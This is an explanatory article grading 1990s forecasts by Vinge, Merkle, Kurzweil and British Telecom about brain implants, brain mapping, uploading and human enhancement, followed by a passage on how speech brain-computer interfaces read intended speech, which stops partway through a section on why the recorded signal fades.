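# How 1990s forecasts of brain implants, uploading and human enhancement turned out

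## Two routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and how a forecast is graded

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a number of futurists, writers and engineers predicted when people would have brain implants, scan and copy brains, and use drugs or genes to sharpen human thought. Some of them expected this work to produce greater-than-human intelligence before artificial intelligence (AI) did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, described four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, along with their users, might "wake up" as one entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they could fairly be called superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways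 to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future would stop working.

The AI route is to build "awake" computers that think without relying on a human brain, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI. Intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for the work on networks and interfaces, increases what a human can do. In 1993 Vinge treated biology as somewhat separate from amplification, but in his notes for a 2005 talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he included bioscience alongside human-computer interfaces as a way to achieve it. The wider sense is more useful because a drug, an altered gene and a better search engine all leave a person doing the thinking.

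The same software can serve both routes, so they can be hard to tell apart in practice. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the software could do the task without the person. Vinge guessed that someone with a PhD and a good 1993 workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The workstation alone would have scored nothing, so this was amplification. A program that does well on the test by itself belongs to the AI route, even if millions of people also use it as an assistant.

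### What the brain technologies have to do

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. The usual figure is 86 billion per human brain, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed the two available studies, which covered nine brains in total, and found support only for an average between 61 and 99 billion. Each neuron has branching dendrites, which take signals in, and a long thin axon, which carries them out. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses*. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and if the difference narrows to roughly 50 millivolts, the neuron fires a pulse called an action potential, or spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons,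 where it releases a chemical across a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The chemical makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. One spike has this effect at hundreds of synapses, the Queensland Brain Institute notes, so following a brain's activity means tracking an enormous number of very short events.

The implant that matters most for the forecasts is the brain-computer interface, a device that links the nervous system to a computer by reading signals from it or writing signals into it. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such implants restore speech. Electrodes record brain activity, and a program called a decoder turns the recording into text or a synthetic voice. The user sees or hears the result and adjusts, and the brain signals change as the user learns. The placement of the electrodes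 affects both the recording and the surgery required. Arrays that pierce the cortex record spikes in the most detail, grids laid on its surface cover more area in less detail, and a device threaded through a blood vessel requires less surgery but picks up a weaker signal.

Such implants are for people who have lost their speech, for example to a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and aim to restore a channel that healthy people already have. To amplify a healthy person's abilities, an implant has to outperform that person's own eyes, ears, voice and fingers by enough to justify brain surgery. The natural measure is the information rate, the number of bits a channel conveys per second after allowing for errors. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different text of the symposium paper, Vinge (1993) thought that 100 bits per second would already be of great use to stroke patients,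 and that a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million.

"Scanning the brain" can refer to two very different tasks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and electroencephalography (EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp) monitor a living brain without surgery, but neither can distinguish single neurons. The anatomical comparison *Of mice and men* gives a density of about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, so a scan with a resolution of one cubic millimetre combines about that many neurons into each reading.

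The other job is to map the connectome, meaning the neurons and all the synapses that join them, and it requires a dead brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

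Whole brain emulation, called uploading when the brain is a person's, needs a program that reproduces how that particular brain works. Even a perfect connectome provides only a wiring diagram. It does not specify how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires, partly because electron microscopes capture very little about the molecules involved. Modellers therefore also want recordings of the brain's activity, which they have to make while the person or animal is alive.

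Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation from a simulation, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. It matches the person's outputs without reproducing what caused them, whereas an emulation would reproduce what went on inside the brain, and so would either have the memory or lack it. A convincing chatbot therefore doesn't show that a forecast of uploading was right. Uploading belongs partly to both routes, since the finished mind is a program, though nobody designed its contents. It fits best with the brain technologies, because nearly everything it needs has to come from neuroscience.

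Genetic enhancement takes longer. Researchers first have to learn which DNA differences go with a trait such as intelligence, which is affected by a great many differences, each with a tiny effect. Clinics could then use embryo selection, which means choosing among IVF embryos by a genetic score, or edit the DNA itself. Either way, the immediate result is a baby, and it takes about two decades to see what the adult can do. Drugs act within hours, but a drug counts as enhancement only if it lifts healthy, rested people above their usual level, which is harder to show than relief of tiredness or illness.

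### Six grades and their rules

Forecasts like these are rarely entirely right or wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers judge the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, with a fifth category for statements they could not classify. The grades below use these five categories and add a sixth for forecasts whose date has not yet arrived.

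| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| True | The thing described existed, or had happened, by the stated date |
| Weakly true | The main claim held by the date, but a lesser detail or the extent fell short |
| Cannot decide | Reasonable readings of the wording lead to different grades, or the needed facts are missing |
| Weakly false | The main claim failed, though a real part of it held by the date |
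| False | The claim failed and nothing substantial in it held by the date |
| Not yet due | The date falls after December 2026 |

A grader starts from the forecaster's exact words. Armstrong and colleagues warn against exaggerating a claim one dislikes until it looks absurd, or weakening a claim one likes until it is safe from refutation. They recommend grading the most reasonable version that events could still refute. Some wording is too vague for even a fair reader to grade with confidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Muehlhauser also points out that vagueness does no harm when every sensible reading leads to the same verdict.

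Each forecast is graded on its date as well as its content. If a device promised for 2009 reached people in 2012, the forecast is false, but a separate note records the delay, because a forecaster whose dates are always a few years too early has understood something that one whose devices never appear has not. Armstrong and colleagues were more forgiving. They read 2009 as a round "ten years from now" and accepted anything that was true by 2011. That is reasonable in a survey of general foresight, but whether brain technologies would arrive before AI is a question about timing, and two years of slack for every forecast would blur the answer. Looser wording is graded more leniently, so "around 2009" leaves room for 2011. A forecast for 2029 stays "not yet due", however good or bad its prospects look in 2026.

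A laboratory demonstration does not satisfy a forecast of common use. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a review by the firm Arb Research that separated forecasts of what a technology could do from forecasts of how it would interact with the economy or the culture. The same distinction applies to implants. One working prototype is enough to fulfill a forecast that a device would be possible, but safety problems, price, regulators or lack of interest could still keep people from routinely wearing it.

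An invented example shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on how the forecast is read. Suppose a futurist wrote in 1998 that "by 2015, memory implants will be available to people who want them". Suppose also that by 2015 one hospital had implanted such a device in twelve patients with epilepsy, who then remembered lists of words somewhat better, and that in 2019 a company began selling it to people with diagnosed memory loss.

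The forecast is better graded "false" than "weakly true", because a healthy person with enough money could not have bought the implant in 2015. "Available to people who want them" describes something close to a market, and a trial on twelve selected patients is a demonstration. A lenient grader would choose "weakly true" because the implant worked and twelve people who wanted one had one. The 2019 sales belong in the note on late arrival, which should also say that buyers needed a diagnosis. If the futurist had predicted only that surgeons would show a memory implant working in a human being by 2015, the same twelve patients would have made the forecast true.

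### Forecasts that name one route, and forecasts that accept any

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and said he was more confident because there were several routes to it. For example, suppose each of the four routes had a 30 per cent chance of success by some date, and success on one did not affect the others. The chance that all four would fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. That leaves a 76 per cent chance that at least one would succeed, compared with 30 per cent for brain interfaces alone.

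Assuming independence is too generous because, according to Vinge's paper, computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be two routes, and the chance of at least one success would drop to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 per cent, still well above the 30 per cent chance for a single route.

A forecast that allows several routes is more likely to come true, but its success is weaker evidence for any one of them. If AI alone produced superhuman intelligence before 2030, Vinge's general forecast would be true, but that would not support the case for implants. Vinge also thought amplification was very likely the easier route, and that comparison needs its own grade. Adding detail, by contrast, makes a forecast more likely to fail. A forecast that an implant will exist, be wireless and be common by 2019 can fail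 on any of the three counts. To deal with this, Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 separate statements, which the volunteers worked through in random order.

The choice of forecasts can sway a score as much as the grading does. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdote. Writers who think it feasible cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless cite a few that failed badly. If a futurist got 10 of 40 forecasts right, the hit rate is 25 per cent, but an admirer who remembers six of the hits and two of the misses will report 75 per cent, and a critic who remembers only misses will report zero. Easy forecasts also distort a score, because anyone can build a good record by predicting, in Muehlhauser's example, that world population will exceed five billion in ten years' time. Arb Research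 therefore also rated difficulty, from 1 for what was already generally known to 5 for a forecast with no trend behind it, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that difficulty is very hard to judge in hindsight.

Karnofsky tried to avoid the bias towards memorable successes by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their entertaining fiction. Arb Research collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and extracted every forecast it could find. Some bias may remain, since readers may still rank these three among the greats partly because their imagined futures aged well. The bias is worse for Vinge and Kurzweil, who are remembered largely for their forecasts. Grading their dull claims along with their striking ones avoids cherry-picking forecasts, but the forecasters are still a biased sample, so their total score is poor evidence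 of how well futurists in general predicted the future.

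## What was predicted between 1988 and 1999

Most forecasters of this period based their dates on the price of computing, which had been falling for decades. That trend gives a fairly definite year for a computer of a given speed. But besides fast computers, most of the forecasts required either that surgeons be able to connect a computer to a healthy brain or that someone write a program that nobody yet knew how to write, and the trend is a poorer guide to when those things would happen.

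### The speed of a brain

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as a human brain. To predict when it will happen, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the brain works and how quickly computers are improving. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed from the retina's. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, gave a shorter calculation of the same kind in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989).

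About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. The cells that send signals along them mostly compare the light at one spot with the light around it. Merkle assumed that each comparison takes about 100 additions and that a cell repeats it 100 times a second, so the retina performs about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) additions per second. The brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina. Scaling the retina's figure by that ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, which Merkle said agreed well with Moravec's estimate.

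Two other methods gave higher figures. Merkle multiplied roughly 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. He also estimated a limit from the brain's energy use. Moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so if the brain uses 10 watts on such signals, impulses can travel a total of at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres each second. He estimated that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre, which gives about the same number of synapse operations. He settled on a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

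The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom. Merkle elsewhere assumed that the cost of computing falls at least a hundredfold per decade, and at that rate a thousandfold error in the brain's speed moves the date when hardware matches the brain by only 15 years. IBM was then building the TF-1, a machine meant to perform 10¹² operations per second in 1991, and Merkle wrote that hardware faster than the brain would come "soon". He gave no year, and he called the software "a major challenge".

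Vinge recorded the views of specialists at an August 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware might be ten billion times too slow.

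If hardware performance kept improving a hundredfold per decade, even a ten-billionfold gap would close in fifty years, but Vinge doubted the trend would last that long. Engineers would need increasingly capable machines to help design new hardware. If those machines never became capable enough, he wrote, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never happen. He thought the same could happen if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right in arguing against machine minds.

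### Merkle's plan for mapping a human brain

Later in 1989, Merkle described how to map a brain's connections in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, a Xerox technical report. He wrote in the abstract that a complete analysis of the cellular connections in a structure as large as the human brain was "only a few decades away".

Merkle wanted the map partly for medicine and partly for AI. After decades of work, he wrote, AI researchers seemed no closer to reproducing common sense, and their successes came from avoiding the central problems. He quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had said the job might take 500 years or be just around the corner. The existence of natural intelligence showed that success was possible, but not when it would come. If evolution took 100 million years, people working a hundred thousand times faster would still need a thousand years. Merkle wrote that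 studying brains directly "might well be faster" than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch, but he gave no date. This is the earliest comparison of the two routes among the forecasts here.

Under Merkle's plan, technicians would cut the brain into about 70,000 sections, each one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick and 14 by 18 centimetres across. Electron microscopes would photograph each section from about 300 angles, and computers would combine the views into a three-dimensional image, much as a hospital CT scanner does with X-rays. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres wide, so Merkle asked for a resolution of 10 nanometres. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes 10 nanometres on a side.

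Merkle calculated that a clear enough image needs about 48,000 electrons through each tiny cube of tissue, or 6.2 × 10²⁵ for the whole brain. A good electron microscope of the time could deliver 6.2 × 10¹⁴ per second, so a thousand of them would take about three years. Merkle admitted that he had chosen both the thousand and the three years rather arbitrarily, since twice as many microscopes would finish in half the time.

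| Item | Merkle's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 electron microscopes | $500 million |
| Tape and tape drives to store the finished map | Up to $200 million |
| Chips to convert the images to digital form | $54 million |
| Imaging chips | $8 million |
| Cutting and handling the sections | $7 million |
| Computing, at the prices of the time | $340 billion |
| Computing, ten years later | $3.4 billion |
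| Computing, twenty years later | $34 million |

Merkle concluded that the project should cost less than a billion dollars "within one to two decades", but by his own figures this would happen only in the second decade. Everything except computing adds up to about $770 million, which leaves $230 million for the computers. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper every ten years, its cost falls from $340 billion to $230 million in about 16 years, or around 2005.

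The predicted date for the tracing software had the least evidence to support it. In 1989 people still traced neurons by eye, which was how they had reconstructed the entire nervous system of a nematode worm. No program had traced neural tissue without help. The closest success was a fully automatic reconstruction of a bed of capillaries, whose outlines are far clearer than those of neurons. Merkle reasoned that if neuroscientists can follow a neuron from image to image, a computer will eventually be able to, but he conceded that "eventually" could mean a few years or a few centuries. He was hopeful because the task was narrow. The lighting never changes, the images cover the whole volume, and the program has to recognise no more than 20 or 30 kinds of object in a cell.

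The plan also required equipment that nobody had built. The largest sections of the right thickness measured 12 by 16 millimetres, about a tenth of the required length and width. Each microscope would have to image a new field of view every 2.4 milliseconds while the section slid beneath it. Merkle listed twenty such assumptions in an appendix and judged how safe each one was.

Merkle proposed, as a first target, the automatic analysis of a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side, in "perhaps a decade". A human brain has more than a billion times the volume of that cube. Merkle argued that analyzing the small cube would require solving nearly all the design and software problems, and that the rest was a matter of budget. This is reasonable if the software makes few mistakes, but at an error rate that a handful of people could correct by hand in a small cube, a whole brain would contain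 far too many errors for them to fix.

The result would be a wiring diagram. The raw images would fill about 10²² bits, or 1.25 zettabytes, which Merkle thought would be too much to store within twenty years. Software would reduce each neuron to a "stick figure" as the images came in, and keep about 100 bits for each synapse. He expected chemical stains to reveal much about how the synapses behave, but left that for another paper. A complete map would therefore fulfil his forecast even if nobody could run it as a simulation.

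Merkle's billion-dollar estimate extends to 2009 and applies only if someone pays for the project. His phrase "a few decades" most naturally means about three, ending in 2019, though a generous reading could allow four, ending in 2029.

### Vinge's window and the easier road

In 1993 Vinge gave a single range of dates for greater-than-human intelligence, by whatever route it arrived: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named the years because Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated every year without ever being proved wrong.

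Vinge based this window on the steady improvement in computer hardware and offered no calculation. He expected a delay after hardware matched the brain, because the software would probably be tricky to write and involve many false starts. Self-aware machines would therefore arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He did not estimate the length of the delay. He suggested that the signs of the event's approach would be machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster.

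Vinge took a stronger view of the two routes than Merkle did. He thought it very likely that intelligence amplification was "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings, whereas an engineer building a machine mind must first find out what people are and then construct all of it. Vinge also offered a precedent, which he called conjectural, for building on something that already works. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an attachment to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive evolution.

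Merkle and Vinge both thought that starting from an existing brain would save work, but they had different plans. Merkle wanted to study the brain so that engineers could build its principles into machines, which would make neuroscience a shortcut to AI. Vinge wanted to keep the person and enhance them. Neither said when one route would be ahead of the other, and Vinge expected advances in each to help the other.

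Most of the amplification projects on Vinge's list needed no surgery, and he thought a computer science department of 1993 could take them on:

- Programs that let people apply their intuition to problems normally left to machines, such as searching a space with many dimensions for its highest point.
- Art made by combining a computer's ability to generate images with a person's taste.
- Chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge wanted to see whether a person could use that strength to play better still.
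- Ways to use computers and networks without sitting in front of a desk.
- Decision aids in which the user guides the program as well as receiving its advice.
- Local networks and rules of procedure that make a team more effective than its members.
- The internet, treated as a combined tool of people and machines. Vinge thought that this was progressing fastest of all and that people greatly underestimated it.

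Vinge gave no dates for these predictions or for the links into the nervous system that he discussed. He was more cautious about those links than his figures alone suggest. He thought a direct link to the brain was feasible if it carried little information, because people learn so flexibly that surgeons might not need to pick out exact neurons. The link of 100 bits per second that he had in mind for stroke patients would replace the menus they otherwise had to use to communicate. The million-bit link through the optic nerve would work only if researchers knew the fine structure of the visual system and could place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

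Vinge thought it would be far harder still to add a new channel to those a person already has. Just sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it", he wrote. He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos, though he expected no success in the first years. His paper called amplification the easier road, but its case for this depended mainly on software, screens and networks, and it gave little reason to expect an implant for adults soon.

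Vinge had also hoped to find that amplification was safer, but he did not. He wrote that a few amplified people would form "a rather sinister elite", with competitive instincts inherited from millions of years of evolution, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

### British Telecom's memory chip

In the summer of 1996 Chris Winter, who led an artificial life team at British Telecom, described an implant he nicknamed the Soul Catcher, which would record a person's whole life. "This is the end of death, immortality in the truest sense," Winter said, according to The Irish Times' *A la recherche du temps perdu*. The chip would connect to the optic nerve behind the eye and work like an aircraft's black box. Someone else could later replay the recording. Police, for instance, might watch a murder through the victim's eyes. Winter added that with the recording and a record of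 the person's genes, the person could be recreated "physically, emotionally and spiritually".

The date came from a forecast by British Telecom's researchers that a chip would hold 10 million megabytes (10 terabytes) within 30 years, over a million times the capacity of the average PC chip of the day. They also expected the capacity of optical fibre to grow within two decades from the equivalent of a million television channels to ten million, enough to transfer the record of a whole lifetime from the chip in a second. *Immortality for everyone on a chip of silicon*, a Science Musings column from September 1996, gives 2025 as the year for the chip and compares its capacity to a library of 30 million volumes.

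The chip's ten terabytes could store only about 32,000 bits for each of the roughly 2.5 billion seconds in an 80-year life. The optic nerve alone might carry about thirty times as much per second, by Vinge's estimate. Compression could perhaps make up the difference for sight, but the researchers had promised that the chip would store thoughts and emotions too.

An Open University professor objected at the time that the recording would be meaningless without an understanding of what was going on in millions of nerve cells across the brain. The Irish Times gives the name as Ken Rose, probably a slip for Steven Rose, the university's well-known neurobiologist. This was the weakest part of the forecast, because a chip on the optic nerve picks up only what the eye sends. A person's thoughts about the sight arise in other cells, so more storage would not help the chip record them.

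Science Musings raised a more practical difficulty: watching a recording of a whole life would take as long as the life itself. The column also treated the idea as an extension of the snapshot camera and the camcorder, and pointed out that tourists were already recording nearly everything they saw. On that view, the implant in Winter's forecast was hardly needed, since a camera outside the body records the same scene.

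Winter's announcement contains two forecasts, both due by 2026. The first is a memory chip of a stated size, which follows from a long-running trend. The second is an implant that records thoughts and sensations, but Winter gave no trend to support it.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave the most detailed set of dates. It described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense and included a timeline of the main points. The book's cover, a newspaper article and a magazine interview gave further dates, and these do not always agree.

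Fourmilab, the website of the programmer John Walker, reproduces the twelve timeline entries for 2009. They include a $1,000 personal computer that performs about a trillion calculations per second, telephones that translate speech, and most text being written by dictation. None is a brain implant. The closest are devices for disabled people, such as pocket reading machines for the blind and computer-controlled braces for people with paralysed legs.

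Kurzweil's computing forecast for 2019 was bolder. He predicted that a $1,000 device would be "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain", as quoted in the online post *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*. He put the brain's speed at 20 million billion calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶, twice the top of Merkle's range. A newspaper and at least one description of the book print "20 billion" instead, which is a million times too low. Kurzweil cannot have meant the smaller number, because the $1,000 computer he predicted for 2009 would already be fifty times faster.

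Together, the two entries imply that a $1,000 machine would become 20,000 times faster in ten years, doubling in speed about every eight months. Merkle had assumed at least a hundredfold increase per decade. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) tests the forecast against a $6,000 device, so the main chapter may have allowed a higher price than the timeline. Even at $6,000, speed would increase more than 3,000-fold.

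Kurzweil thought this pace was plausible because he believed that progress speeds up. He told Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, that a change that once took 30 years would take only seven in the future. He called this the law of accelerating returns. He argued that each better technology supplies tools for improving the others, and that competition rewards companies for building slightly more intelligent machines, so only repealing capitalism would stop the acceleration.

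The chapter on 2019 makes modest predictions about brain scanning. By then, researchers have made significant progress in working out the brain's methods from scans and have begun to use those methods in designing artificial neural networks. Like Merkle, Kurzweil saw the brain as a source of designs for AI. He told Zacks that computing power was necessary but not sufficient, and that the most promising place to find the software of intelligence was the brain, the one working example, which "is not hidden from us".

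Kurzweil predicted that in the 2020s neural implants would no longer be only for disabled people, and that most people would have them to improve their senses, memory, reasoning and creativity, according to *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 Christian Science Monitor article about his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book's cover says that by about 2030 information will enter the brain "along direct neural pathways". A description of the book on Skoob, a readers' website, says that most humans will have implants by 2030 and that people without them will find it increasingly difficult to function in society.

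These summaries come from a journalist and from blurbs, so their exact wording should not be relied on too heavily. But they agree on the substance, and the forecast is demanding. "Most people" means more than half of a very large population, and implants that restore a lost ability don't count. The deadline is either the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on the version.

The newspaper article gives the most precise dates for scanning and uploading. It reports that by 2020 to 2025 "we will have the resolution, speed, bandwidth to scan the entire ...". Kurzweil then says that by 2029 it will be possible to scan a person's brain, record every detail that matters to how it processes information, and recreate those processes in a computer. By 2040 "this will be a routine occurrence". Ten months later, Zacks took the book to mean that uploading would become routine in the second half of the century,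 and Kurzweil did not correct the date.

Zacks also asked how anyone could scan a brain in such detail. Kurzweil answered that scanners could already resolve the necessary features if the scanning tip was right next to them, but that it was hard to get the tip to every part of the brain without destroying the brain. He proposed sending a swarm of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to scan whatever was next to them and communicate over a wireless network. He said all of this was already feasible except for the size and the cost.

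Kurzweil expected trends in size and cost to make the scanning robots feasible by about 2030. He said that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. Over 30 years, that would make a device about 176 times shorter and more than five million times smaller in volume. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only size. A robot in a capillary also needs power, a way to move and a way to avoid blocking the blood supply, and Kurzweil gave Zacks no trend for any of these.

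Kurzweil did raise one objection to uploading, which was that the copy might not be the same person. If someone scanned him in his sleep and the new Kurzweil announced the next morning that the old body and brain were no longer needed, he told Zacks, he "might see some flaw" in that argument. He had not yet worked out how a person would cross over into the copy. This objection matters a good deal to a forecast that people will routinely want a copy, though not to a forecast that a working one will exist.

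Few of the dated predictions concern biology, and those that do are about illness and ageing. In the timeline, bioengineered treatments greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009. Kurzweil told Zacks that within ten years bioengineering would be adding at least a year to human life spans every year.

Reporters at the time were willing to consider such claims largely because of Kurzweil's record. The Christian Science Monitor advised its readers to take him very seriously, and cited two of his 1990 forecasts about computing, that a worldwide information network would emerge and that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.

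### The forecasts and their due dates

In the table, periods such as "within 30 years" start from the year of publication, except in Moravec's estimate, where the period starts from the 1992 workshop. A forecast for a decade, such as "the 2020s", runs to the last year of that decade.

| Forecast | Author | Year | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware matches the brain's speed | Moravec, as reported by Vinge | 1988, endorsed 1992 | 2002 to 2032 |
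| Automatic analysis of a 100-micron cube of brain tissue | Merkle | 1989 | About 1999 |
| A full map of a human brain is possible for under $1 billion, if someone funds it | Merkle | 1989 | 1999 to 2009 |
| A complete analysis of the human brain's connections | Merkle | 1989 | About 2019, or 2029 on a generous reading |
| Analysing brains may be faster than inventing AI from scratch | Merkle | 1989 | None given |
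| Greater-than-human intelligence by any route | Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 |
| Amplification is a much easier road than AI | Vinge | 1993 | None given |
| A brain link of 100 bits per second for stroke patients | Vinge | 1993 | None given |
| An optic nerve link of about 1 million bits per second | Vinge | 1993 | None given |
| Optical fibre carries ten times as much | British Telecom, in The Irish Times | 1996 | 2016 |
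| A memory chip holds 10 million megabytes | British Telecom, in The Irish Times | 1996 | 2025 or 2026 |
| An implanted chip records every thought and sensation | Winter, in Science Musings | 1996 | 2026 |
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second | Kurzweil, in Fourmilab's list | 1999 | 2009 |
| Bioengineered treatments greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease | Kurzweil, in Fourmilab's list | 1999 | 2009 |
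| A $1,000 device matches the human brain's speed | Kurzweil | 1999 | 2019 |
| Significant progress in working out the brain's methods from scans | Kurzweil | 1999 | 2019 |
| Equipment can scan an entire human brain | Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor | 1999 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Most people have neural implants | Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor | 1999 | 2029 (2030 in the book's description) |
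| A computer recreates one person's scanned brain | Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor | 1999 | 2029 |
| Information enters the brain along direct neural pathways | Cover of Kurzweil's book | 1999 | About 2030 |
| Uploading is routine | Kurzweil, in The Christian Science Monitor | 1999 | 2040 |
| Bioengineering adds a year to life spans every year | Kurzweil, to Zacks | 2000 | 2010 |
| Tiny robots can scan a brain from inside | Kurzweil, to Zacks | 2000 | About 2030 |

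## Brain implants, 1998 to 2026

When Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, surgeons were already fitting cochlear implants for deafness and deep brain stimulators for tremor, both of which send electrical signals into the nervous system. Reading signals from the brain was much harder. A man in Georgia, almost completely paralysed by a stroke, was learning to move a cursor with the activity of a few neurons, and hardly anyone else had tried. Since then, implants have advanced most in reading signals, especially after 2020.

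### How an implant reads an intention

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant that one man has used at home for more than 3,800 hours. The man, known as T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. He can move his eyes and has slight neck movement, but strangers cannot understand his speech.

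Surgeons placed four small silicon plates, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, in the strip of cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Each electrode picks up clear spikes only from cells within about a tenth of a millimetre. At the neuron density of human temporal cortex, a sphere of that radius holds about 100 neurons. The 256 electrodes therefore have fewer than 30,000 neurons within range, out of tens of billions, and record clearly from only some of those.

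The equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software removes the slow waves that large populations of cells produce, along with noise that all the electrodes on a plate share. It counts a spike whenever the voltage dips past a threshold of 4.5 times the electrode's usual fluctuation, without working out which neuron fired. It also measures the signal's power at the frequencies where spikes occur, and summarizes both measurements over intervals of 10 to 20 milliseconds.

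The decoder is an artificial neural network that uses these measurements to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, the probability that T15 is trying to make each phoneme (a basic sound of English, such as "sh" or "ee"). Language models combine those probabilities with statistics about which words tend to follow which, and find the most likely sentence using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on T15's voice before his illness can read them aloud.

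To train a decoder, researchers need recordings of brain activity paired with the words the person meant to say. Nobody can make out those words by listening, so the researchers show a sentence on a screen and ask the person to try to say it. Willett, Kunz and colleagues collected 10,850 such sentences from a woman with ALS for *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023). Each test day began with another 260 to 480 sentences, and recording them and retraining the decoder took 140 minutes on average.

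The language model corrects many of the network's errors. When the woman used a vocabulary of 50 words, the network got 21 per cent of the phonemes wrong, but only 9.1 per cent of the words were wrong, because few of the 50 words sound alike. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the word error rate rose to 23.8 per cent. Willett and colleagues later cut that to 17.4 per cent by running a better language model on the same brain recordings. In their analysis, each doubling of the number of electrodes also cut the word error rate by a little under half.

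These decoders read attempted movement. Two of the plates in the 2023 study lay in a region that controls the mouth and face. From one second of activity in that region, a simple program could identify which of 50 words the woman was attempting with 94 per cent accuracy. The other two plates lay in part of Broca's area, which neurologists have long linked to speech planning, and accuracy was below 12 per cent. Speech implants work this well because the brain keeps sending detailed instructions to paralysed muscles, even after years. Researchers know of no comparable signal for decoding memories or private opinions.

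### Why the signal fades

Because an electrode's range is so short, small changes in the tissue matter. The brain surrounds a foreign object with a scar of glia, the brain's supporting cells. This scar, a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, keeps neurons away from the metal, and some of the nearest neurons die. The membranes covering the brain can also grow beneath a plate of electrodes and lift it out.

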